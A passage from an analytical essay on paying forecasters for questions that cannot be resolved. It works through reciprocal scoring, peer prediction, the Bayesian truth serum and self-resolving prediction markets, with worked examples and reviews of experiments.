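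ForecastBench also tests simpler models, without search tools, both with and without the market price. On its scale, where always answering 50% scores 50, these models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The leading systems can do their own research, so their scores would presumably fall less without the price. These prices exist because traders expect the questions to resolve, so a model asked whether the 2009 stimulus worked, or what the world will be like in 2126, will usually have no market price to use.

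## Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues designed a way to pay forecasters for answering questions that have no market price and no outcome to wait for. A sponsor recruits forecasters with proven records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. The sponsor can pay as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question concerns the year 2126 or a policy that no government tried.

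Suppose the two teams estimate how much the 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment at the end of 2010. One forecaster says 1.2 percentage points, and the other team's median is 0.9. The sponsor subtracts some multiple of the squared difference, 0.09, from a maximum prize. Nobody needs to know the true effect. The sponsor hopes that forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and report honestly will find that doing the same is the best way to match it.

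### Why lazy agreement is stable

Karger and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty with an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with almost no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer, and nothing otherwise.

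If all three answer 0, they all win. Bob could do the modeling and answer 500 million instead, but then his answer wouldn't match the others and he would lose the prize. The outcome is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can win more by changing only their own answer. The same is true if all three answer 100 million or 500 million. The sponsor can't tell which equilibrium is the good one, because the forecasters agree perfectly in each.

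Now suppose that Anna always does the modeling, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one forecaster always does. They also believe that everyone who does the modeling will reach the same answer. The three can no longer all agree on 0, so Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the modeling too, even if they don't know which forecaster always does it.

Karger and colleagues conclude that 500 million is now the only equilibrium, though strictly it is the only one in which anybody wins. If Bob and Charlie both answer 0, neither can win by switching alone, because the other would still disagree with Anna, so each has to expect the other to make the effort too.

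The payment that Karger and colleagues recommend for real tournaments depends on the other team's median, which also gives Anna less influence. If ten of the eleven people on the other team answer 0 and one answers 500 million, the median is 0, and a forecaster who answers 0 gets the full prize. Forecasters therefore have to believe that most of the other team is diligent, so the main protection against laziness is choosing whom to recruit.

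*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 Astral Codex Ten column, gives a less formal argument for the method. If all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. This is plausible when the way to work out the answer is obvious. But for pandemic deaths over a century, teams might more easily settle on the first figure in a web search.

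### A model of honest reporting

The paper also has a mathematical model in which forecasters care at least a little about the truth. Let θ be the true value. A forecaster who spends effort e on research obtains an estimate s, which equals θ plus a random error with variance 1/e, so more effort gives a more precise estimate. The forecaster then reports a number f to maximize

−α·(f − θ)² − π·(f − f̄)² − C(e)

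where f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best report is

f = (α·E[θ] + π·E[f̄]) / (α + π)

where E[θ] and E[f̄] are what the forecaster expects the truth and the others' average to be. (The paper leaves out the division by α + π, apparently by mistake.)

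Suppose the forecaster's research suggests 500 million deaths. In the model, people have no prior information, so every value seemed equally likely to them before their research. The forecaster's best estimate of θ is therefore 500 million. If the others report their own estimates honestly, their errors cancel out and their average equals θ, so the best estimate of f̄ is also 500 million. Any weighted average of these two estimates is 500 million, so honesty is the best strategy.

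Caring about the truth matters here even if α is small. If α were zero, everyone answering 0 would again be an equilibrium. When α is positive, each forecaster wants to move a little from 0 toward their own estimate. The others expect this and move further, and this continues until everyone reports what they found.

The prize also encourages research. With honest reports, the expected penalty for inaccuracy is (α + π)/e. If each unit of effort lowers a person's payoff by 1, for example, the best amount of effort is √(α + π). With α = 1, raising the prize from 0 to 3 doubles the effort and halves the variance of each person's error.

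### What changes when forecasters share information

Real forecasters usually do have prior information, much of it from the same news stories and research papers. Karger and colleagues don't work out this case, but it is easy to add to their model. Suppose everyone has a common prior, which means that they all start from the same probabilities, and let m be its average. After doing some research, an honest forecaster reports

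w·s + (1 − w)·m

where w is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the research is more reliable relative to the prior.

The number m is a better guide to other people's forecasts than to the truth, because all of those forecasts depend on it. If the others put weight k on their own research, their average forecast is k·θ + (1 − k)·m. A forecaster doesn't know θ and has to use the honest estimate of it, so they expect this average to be

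k·w·s + (1 − k·w)·m

In the formula for the best report, the weight on s is then (αw + πkw) / (α + π). In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so this must equal k, which gives

k = αw / (α + π·(1 − w))

If w is 0.5 and α and π are both 1, k is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Suppose the common prior suggests 100 million deaths and a forecaster's research suggests 500 million. An honest forecaster would report 300 million, but the equilibrium report is 233 million. Raising the prize widens the gap. When π is 9, k falls to 0.09 and the report to 136 million. If forecasters care only about the prize, they all report 100 million and have no reason to do research.

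The distortion is small when research teaches people much more than they already knew. For example, when w is 0.95 and α and π are again 1, k is 0.90. A sponsor could undo the distortion by working backward from the reports, but only if it knew m, w and how much the forecasters care about the truth.

### A test on questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes people accurate by using questions that would soon resolve. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles. The 50th was the value they thought the outcome was equally likely to be above or below, and the 5th was the value they thought it had a 5% chance of being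 below.

Karger and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. In the control group, a lottery decided who won. The table shows each group's median score, measured in standard deviations of the control group's scores. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

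| Group | 50th percentile only | All five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the 50th percentile, which Karger and colleagues chose in advance as their main measure, the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group and clearly more accurate than the control group. It also put in about as much work as the Brier group. On all five percentiles together, it did worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

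This second result is hard to interpret because the measure rewards narrow ranges. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five percentiles. In the paper's illustration, someone gives percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for a day that turns out to be 75 degrees, and the total is 1,125. Someone who gave 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 would get a much better total of 135, despite giving only a 5% chance to a temperature below 78. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain much of its advantage.

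The reciprocal group seems to have forecast the outcomes rather than the superforecasters' opinions. Its median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 but far from the superforecasters' 75,000. For earthquakes, the reciprocal group forecast 133, the Brier group 130 and the superforecasters 180. The method works only if people behave this way. But participants had read in the instructions that superforecasters were very accurate, and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. A second group given the payment rule without this advice would have shown whether the rule alone is enough to produce this behavior.

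A larger limitation, Lehmann points out, is that the study did not have two groups predict each other. The superforecasters were a fixed target, and their prizes depended on the actual outcomes (although the reciprocal group was told that those prizes depended on matching other superforecasters). Participants couldn't influence the target, so lazy agreement between the two sides was impossible. They may also have assumed that the superforecasters' forecasts were much closer to the truth than their own. The result is good evidence that ordinary people will try to be accurate when paid to match experts, but it doesn't show how two equally skilled teams would behave when predicting each other.

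Lehmann's review describes two similar experiments. In one, Atanasov and colleagues scored people's forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other people's forecasts. This improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. In the other, people forecast how much money films would make and earned more the closer they were to the group's median forecast. The same people were much more accurate when their pay depended on the true figures, but the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard.

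### Forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies

Karger and colleagues then tried the method on questions that can't be resolved. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated the 2020 figure under each of 13 policies, assuming the government adopted it immediately and nothing else changed. Because adoption was assumed to be immediate, forecasters didn't have to consider the circumstances in which a government would choose each policy. The difference between the 2020 estimates with and without a policy is that policy's expected effect.

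Forecasters worked alone for the first four days of the two-week tournament. After that, they could use message boards and see their own team's median. The table shows some of the combined results.

| Policy | Expected reduction in 2020 deaths |
|---|---|
| Stay-at-home order, mask mandate and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
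| Mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 0 |

The estimates look sensible in some ways. For example, the forecasters expected the package in the first row to prevent fewer deaths than the 64,750 they expected from its three parts added together, which makes sense if people who stay at home need masks less. The exact figures are less reliable. The median forecast of deaths was 285,000 without a new policy and 255,000 with a mask mandate, a difference of 30,000, but the paper lists a reduction of 20,750.

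The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable results. But both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so they might have agreed just as much if they had been paid a flat fee. The study had no flat-fee teams for comparison.

The forecasters were also far too optimistic about the epidemic. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, according to the paper's main text, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The median of their 95th percentiles for 2021 was 300,000, so the typical forecaster gave a toll that high less than a 5% chance. Other projections at the time were similar, and the forecasters could still have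 been right about which policies would work best. But the death tolls were the only part of the exercise that anyone could check directly, and forecasters with excellent records got them badly wrong after working for two weeks under reciprocal scoring.

Later research on the policies supports some of the rankings. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 areas in Europe in which limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had also ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom. However, several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most actual American orders. That may be right, but no later study covers exactly the policy the forecasters considered, which makes it easy to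 explain away a mismatch.

After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%. The most common reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The model with a common prior predicts this behavior, since a median that the whole team can see gives everyone the same starting point. A 15% difference is fairly small, though people may understate it even in an anonymous survey.

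### Shared biases, private knowledge and collusion

Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic about pandemics will earn more by sounding optimistic too. Karger and colleagues' answer is to recruit people whose records show no bias. This works only for biases that showed up in forecasts on past questions. For example, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. A member of that group who foresaw the progress, and knew that the others didn't, would have lost money under this scoring by saying so.

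In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth" and may come from shared misconceptions. They also say that the method fails if the teams can guess each other's starting views. For example, forecasters who knew that the other team consisted of China hawks worried about biological warfare could imitate them without doing any research.

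A related problem concerns facts that few people know. In Lehmann's example, two players see a picture and earn a reward if they describe it with the same word. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognize the species. Similarly, a forecaster who has read an important article in an uncommon language may score better by ignoring it.

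Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a team of 12, as in the COVID-19 study, it is 28%. The chances won't be independent if nobody on the team reads the article's language. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to questions where the evidence is public but hard to analyze than to questions where a few insiders know the crucial facts.

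Forecasters might also save effort by guessing, or by coordinating answers with a friend on the other team. To discourage guessing, Karger and colleagues suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having outside judges reward the best written explanations. To prevent collusion, they suggest keeping team membership secret, or using several teams and comparing each forecaster with randomly chosen members of the others. These precautions seem reasonable, but neither study compared teams with and without them. Lehmann suspects that skilled forecasters would be better at colluding than the people in the June 2021 experiment.

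All the questions in that experiment resolved within a month, so it can't show how accurate the method is over decades. The 2022 report proposes studying this with paired questions, a procedure it calls shadowing. Organizers would ask forecasters to predict both an event several years away and the other team's median forecast, then track how well each kind of forecast did as the years passed. Karger and colleagues expect forecasts made under reciprocal scoring to lose accuracy more slowly, partly because forecasters who know they will get a score within days should take more care, but this is only a projection so far. With quick feedback about what colleagues think, people could also learn to predict their colleagues without learning anything about the world.

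### Rewarding useful questions

Reciprocal scoring might also give forecasters credit for asking good questions. The 2022 report suggests having teams propose short-term questions whose answers would change people's views about a distant risk. Other skilled forecasters, paid by reciprocal scoring, would then make two forecasts of a later event X, one supposing that the answer to the short-term question is yes and one supposing that it is no. Apart from a small constant in the denominator, the proposed measure of a question's value is

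Evidence Ratio = |average P(X if yes) − average P(X if no)| / average standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much the forecasters disagree with one another in each case.

In the report's made-up example, the short-term question is whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is global economic growth of more than 15% a year by 2045. Forecasters give X a 45% chance if the answer is yes and 10% if it is no. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points in both cases, the ratio is 35/10, or 3.5. The report compares this with the question of whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series in 2030. Forecasters give X a 15% chance whether or not the team wins, so the ratio is 0.

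Organizers could therefore reward a useful question before anyone knows its answer. But the ratio measures only how informative forecasters think the question is, so it will be high even if they all wrongly believe that programming scores predict economic growth. The short-term questions also have to resolve within a few years, so this method helps people choose among checkable questions but may miss what matters most about the distant risk.

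### When two groups of experts disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied these ideas on a larger scale, rewarding some predictions of other participants' views. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, forecasters went through four stages of discussion and had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

In the earlier example, Anna's diligence helps because Bob and Charlie expect to reach her answer if they do the same work. The tournament casts doubt on the assumption that diligent forecasters will agree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussing the same questions barely changed either group's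 views.

A sponsor who wants one number must therefore decide whose median forecasters should try to match. Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle this, because Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall. Pooling the two groups doesn't settle it either, because the median then depends on how many of each take part. If every superforecaster gave some catastrophe a 1% chance and every expert gave it 5%, the median would be 5% with the tournament's 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but 1% if those numbers were swapped.

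### Predicting other people as a test of skill

Comparing forecasters with their peers may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for settling questions. The usual way to find them is slow. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends starting with thousands of people and at least 100 questions that resolve over six to nine months, if the organizers have the resources. Much of that time is needed to average out luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. The second will get the better Brier score if the event happens, so the worse forecaster will look better 70% of the time. If a large crowd's average forecast is 68%, comparing both people with the crowd identifies the better one immediately.

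*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* tested this idea in simulations and with 894 people, who made forecasts and predicted what others would forecast. Scores based on other people's forecasts measured skill more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) identified talented forecasters by their similarity to their peers, before any question had resolved.

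In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict the forecasts of both the average forecaster and a superforecaster. Those who did this well also tended to make accurate forecasts of their own. Participants could then revise their original forecasts, and there was some evidence that thinking about other people's views improved the revised forecasts.

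A test of general abilities is even quicker. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that combines real forecasting questions with tasks such as updating a probability after new evidence. Scores on the test explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy, and the top fifth of test-takers forecast about as well as superforecasters. A sponsor could use a test like this to choose the teams for reciprocal scoring.

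Scores based on similarity to peers can penalize a forecaster for being right when the crowd is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein ask readers to imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same forecast while the last gives a very different one. The 19 may share the same information and its bias, while the twentieth may know something useful. A score based on similarity to the crowd would still rank the twentieth last. One alternative is a contribution score, which measures how much less accurate the crowd becomes when the organizers remove a given person's forecast. But calculating it requires knowing the outcome, so it can't show whether the twentieth forecaster was right about an unresolvable question.

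## Bayesian truth serum, peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay for a report according to its statistical relation to other people's reports. Economists and computer scientists have worked on these schemes for more than twenty years, mostly for use in product reviews, surveys and student grading. The simplest scheme, called output agreement, pays two people if they give the same answer. Most of the later designs are attempts to repair a basic flaw in it.

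### Why paying for a match fails

Suppose two guests stay at the same hotel on different nights. A website asks each of them whether the stay was good or bad, and pays them $1 each if their answers match. Half of all hotels are well run, and 85% of stays there are good. The other half are badly run, and 45% of stays there are good. Everyone knows these figures. They come from an example about products in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004).

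After a bad stay, a guest thinks the chance that the hotel is well run is only about 21%, down from 50%. But the other guest still probably had a good stay, with a chance of

0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54

If the other guest is honest, the disappointed one earns 54 cents on average by answering "good" and 46 cents by telling the truth. A guest who enjoyed the stay also does best by answering "good". Everyone therefore answers "good", and the website gets no information about the hotel.

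People who are paid for matching each other's answers report what they expect the others to say, as in the game with the picture of a lynx, so they leave out anything that only one of them knows.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues solve this by treating each review as a forecast of the other guest's review. The guest still says only "good" or "bad". From that report, the website calculates the chance that the other guest will say "good", which is 54% after a report of "bad" and 71% after a report of "good". It then scores this forecast against the other guest's report, using a proper scoring rule such as the logarithmic score.

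The disappointed guest thinks there is a 54% chance that the other will say "good", so the expected scores are

"bad": 0.54·ln(0.54) + 0.46·ln(0.46) ≈ −0.69

"good": 0.54·ln(0.71) + 0.46·ln(0.29) ≈ −0.75

An honest report now has the better expected score, because it produces the forecast that the guest believes. Guests don't have to calculate anything themselves, as long as they trust the website to calculate correctly and expect the other guest to be honest.

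The website can add a constant to make every payment positive and multiply the scores to make paying attention worthwhile. In this example, a guest who always says "good" without thinking scores about −0.656 on average, and one who reports honestly scores about −0.632. If the guest values the effort of paying attention at $1, the website must multiply the scores by about 42. The payment for a report of "good" then varies by about $38, depending on what the other guest says.

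People who dislike risk may not behave as the theory predicts when their scores depend heavily on luck. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier schemes assume people care only about their average score. They propose a stronger standard, which requires that honesty be at least as likely as any other strategy to exceed any given score. They observe that no existing scheme naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions.

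The website also has to know how often guests have good stays at good hotels and at bad ones. It could estimate this from past reviews, but a sponsor asking about the stimulus has no comparable record.

Guests could also agree to say "good" every time. Each would then score ln(0.71), or −0.34, much better than the −0.63 they get from honesty. No guest would gain by being the only one to switch to "bad", since that would score ln(0.54), or −0.62. This is an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than the honest one. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that this always happens when two people each give one of two answers to a single question and the scheme uses only those answers. People who would have told the truth without being paid could therefore learn to be dishonest because of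 the payments.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the sponsor to know any probabilities in advance. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of people will choose each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted earn a positive score. People also earn a score for their predictions, which is zero if they are exactly right and negative otherwise.

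Suppose a sponsor asks 100 economists whether the 2009 stimulus was worth its cost. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 50% will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 29% for "yes" and 66% for "no". Since 40% said yes, a "yes" answer scores ln(0.40/0.29), or about 0.33.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Answer score | Prediction score | Total |
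|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 29% | +0.33 | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| No | 60% | 66% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The economists who said no lost points, but honesty was still their best choice given what they knew. They expected 80% to agree with them, but they expected the average prediction for "no" to be only about 73%, because those who disagreed would predict a smaller share. They therefore expected "no" to be surprisingly common. The economists who said yes expected the same of their own answer, with 50% saying yes against an average prediction of about 32%.

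This works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites an experiment in which students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign thought more of their fellow students would do it than students who refused did. Dozens of later studies found the same pattern.

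Besides this pattern, the proof assumes that everyone starts from a common prior and updates it correctly, so that people who give the same answer also make the same predictions. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that in practice the predictions of people who give the same answer vary considerably. The proof also assumes a sample so large that no single answer affects the result. Weaver and Prelec say honesty remains the best strategy even in very small samples, but *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to language models, cites a counterexample with three respondents. It also notes that scores have no lower limit when someone predicts 0% or 100%.

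The truth serum has uninformative equilibria too. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will, each person scores zero. Everyone's scores always sum to zero, so the group can't raise its average by colluding or by answering honestly, even though honest answers to hard questions take work.

### Comparing agreement across tasks

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to pay people less for lazy agreement than for honesty, provided that they answer several similar questions. In the hotel example, two guests have both stayed at one hotel, and each has also stayed at a hotel the other hasn't visited. The website pays them $1 if they agree about the shared hotel, but deducts $1 if their reports about the two different hotels match. The guests don't know which reports will count toward the reward and which toward the penalty.

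Guests who always say "good" match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Honest guests give matching reports 62.5% of the time about the shared hotel and 54.5% of the time about different hotels, so they earn 8 cents on average.

The disappointed guest no longer has a reason to lie, because guests now earn money by agreeing more often than they would by chance. Saying "good" has a 54% chance of matching a report about the same hotel, but a 65% chance of matching one about a different hotel, because most stays are good. For "bad", the chances are 46% for the same hotel and 35% for a different one.

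Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two answers, such as grades from 1 to 5. Their version rewards any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would predict, so a 4 and a 5 for the same essay might count as agreement. Under their assumptions, honesty earns at least as much as any other strategy, and strictly more than strategies that ignore the evidence.

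But people could also agree on something easier to observe than quality. Graders who all gave high marks to long essays would agree more often on the same essay than on different ones, and earn money without reading any of them. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to fix this by checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth.

The other limitation, which is more serious for unresolvable questions, is that these designs need at least three independent tasks of the same kind. They need many more if the sponsor has to learn from the reports which answers tend to occur together. A sponsor can find hundreds of hotels or essays, but an unresolvable question may concern a single event, such as the American stimulus of 2009.

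### A market that ends at random

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a scheme that works for a single question and also combines what people know into one forecast. Forecasters take turns, and each one sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know and reports a new probability. After each report, the market has a fixed probability α of ending. The last k forecasters get a flat fee, and the scheme pays everyone else according to how far they moved the forecast toward the final one.

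If the previous forecast was p, a forecaster reported q and the final forecast is r, the payment is

r·ln(q/p) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. If everyone gives the same number, they all earn zero, apart from the flat fees.

A sponsor who wants about T people to receive these scores sets α to 1/(T + k). With T = 20 and k = 5, the market has a 4% chance of ending after each report and lasts for 25 reports on average. Each forecaster has an 18% chance of being among the last five and getting the flat fee.

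The random ending deals with a problem that Miller and colleagues had noticed in chains of reviewers. If everyone knows who will report last, that person has no reason to be honest, since there will be no later report to compare theirs with. The person before them then can't rely on the last report, and each earlier reviewer can lose the reason to be honest in the same way. In the self-resolving market, nobody knows whether they are near the end.

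### How the last forecaster stands in for the truth

The scheme depends on a fact about probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the answer is yes. A later forecaster will learn everything this person knows, plus one more piece of evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. There is a 60% chance that the new evidence will favor yes, which would raise the forecast to 87.5%, and a 40% chance that it will favor no, which would lower it to 43.75%. The average is

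0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 43.75% = 70%

So the best prediction of a better-informed person's forecast is one's own forecast. This didn't apply to the disappointed hotel guest, because the other guest didn't know about the bad stay. In the market, the last forecaster has seen every earlier report and taken it into account.

People can also use their reports to mislead later forecasters. A confident forecast that nearly matches a confident final forecast pays more than an uncertain forecast that exactly matches an uncertain final one, so someone might gain by pushing the market toward certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this influence fades as later forecasters add their own evidence.

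The market needs more later forecasters when their evidence is weaker. If each has evidence that is right 75% of the time, the formula guarantees that 30 of them will keep the expected distortion below one percentage point. If their evidence is right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149. Making honesty the most profitable choice can require far fewer. When each person's evidence points to either yes or no, six are enough at either accuracy, because the only believable lie is to claim the opposite of what one saw. When evidence comes in finer grades, people can exaggerate slightly, so more forecasters are needed.

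### Where the assumptions are weak

The proof assumes a common prior. Robert Aumann proved that people who share a prior, are fully rational and know each other's probabilities can't go on disagreeing. But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI after four months of discussion. Suppose half the people in a market are experts who will always say 20%, and half are superforecasters who will always say 1%. An expert expects the final forecast to average 10.5%, and earns the most by reporting that instead of 20%.

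The forecasters' evidence must also be independent given the truth, meaning that their errors have no common source. If ten people read the same article, they have only one piece of evidence. Suppose the article justifies odds of 3 to 1 in favor of yes. If each reader treats the earlier forecasts as separate evidence, the odds after ten reports will be 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. Fully rational forecasters would avoid this mistake if they knew where everyone's information came from, but in the market they see only numbers. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need the same assumption to guarantee honesty. However, a trader who notices the double counting in an ordinary market can bet against it and collect when the question resolves, while the same trader may lose money in a self-resolving market.

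Participants must also be informed, and the model assumes they get their information without effort. On a difficult question, most of the effort goes into getting that information. Srinivasan and colleagues leave effort and risk aversion to future work, and say that testing the market on real people is the most important next step.

Finally, peer prediction assumes that people care only about their payment. Someone who owns the hotel, or whose party passed the stimulus, may give up a few dollars to influence the result. The simplest self-resolving market, which pays according to its closing price, is especially vulnerable. A manipulator can push the price up, and traders who push it back down can't count on a profit, because no outcome will ever prove them right.

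Choosing the last forecaster at random makes manipulation harder. If 3 of 20 participants are manipulators and everyone is equally likely to come last, a manipulator has a 15% chance of setting the final forecast. Manipulators can also mislead honest participants who report after them, so their total effect could be larger. Honest participants still need some reason to expect honesty from each other, and even a small chance that the question will resolve would help. The scheme may therefore work best as a backup for questions that might or might not resolve.

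### Experiments with people

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people whether they recognized names and terms, a third of which were invented so that dishonesty could be detected. In the first experiment, 133 people saw 72 items, and some of them earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. In the second, 117 students saw 60 items, the bonus was 25 cents, and those scored with the truth serum saw what each answer had earned. The table shows how often people claimed to recognize invented items.

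| Incentive | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None for honesty or exaggeration | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for claiming recognition | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost completely offset the bonus for exaggerating. Some of this effect could have come from the instructions, which told people that honesty would pay. Weaver and Prelec therefore ran a third experiment, in which 27 people saw their payments but received no explanation of them. These participants claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items, and made such claims less often as the survey went on. This suggests they learned from the payments, although the effect was smaller than when people knew what the scheme was for.

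The scores also depended on how honest the group was. In the first experiment, Weaver and Prelec calculated truth serum scores for the people who had received only the bonus for exaggerating. In that group, claiming to recognize an invented item would have scored higher than denying it. The formula rewards answers that are surprisingly common, and in a dishonest group these can be lies. The formula also doesn't correct sincere mistakes. Even under the truth serum, 54% of people in the second experiment said they recognized "interjunction", an invented term that resembles "interjection".

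Evidence about uninformative equilibria is mixed. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, which used a multiplayer game. Shnayder and colleagues consider it compelling evidence that these equilibria matter in practice. They also cite another study from the same year in which the problem didn't appear, but its participants had many possible answers to choose from, which made it harder to coordinate on one.

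The main worry about self-resolving markets is that traders will ignore the question and guess what other traders will do. John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a contest in which people try to predict which faces others will find prettiest. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest that traders will instead take the question at face value, because its content is the only thing they can all expect one another to notice.

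An experiment compared ordinary and self-resolving markets using six people and ten imaginary urns of black and white balls. For each urn, three people traded in an ordinary market, which paid according to the true percentage of black balls. The other three traded in a self-resolving market, which paid according to its own closing price and closed at a time they couldn't predict. Everyone received a few random draws from the urn as evidence. The average squared error was 0.033 in the ordinary markets and 0.012 in the self-resolving ones.

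That difference comes almost entirely from one urn, on which the ordinary market was wrong by 44 percentage points. Without that urn, the averages are about 0.014 and 0.013, so the self-resolving markets did about as well as the ordinary ones. A later experimental comparison, Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets*, also found nearly equal average accuracy.

These results show that traders don't have to end up guessing what other traders will do, but an urn is an easy case because every trader knew what kind of evidence the others had and nobody had a reason to manipulate the price. The instructions in the first study also said that the closing price represented the market's judgment of the probability, which may have encouraged people to answer the question as asked. Both studies compared ordinary markets with self-resolving ones, but the 2018 design didn't include the flat fees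 or the fixed chance of ending after each report that Srinivasan and colleagues later proposed.

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) describes a more recent scheme that is simple enough to explain to participants as a bet. People bet on whether the share of "yes" answers to a question will be higher or lower than expected, and their bets reveal their own answers. Suppose the question is whether they have ever cheated on their taxes, and the expected share is 30%. Someone who has cheated will tend to think cheating is more common, perhaps 40%, and so will bet on "higher". Someone who hasn't may think it is 25% and bet on "lower".

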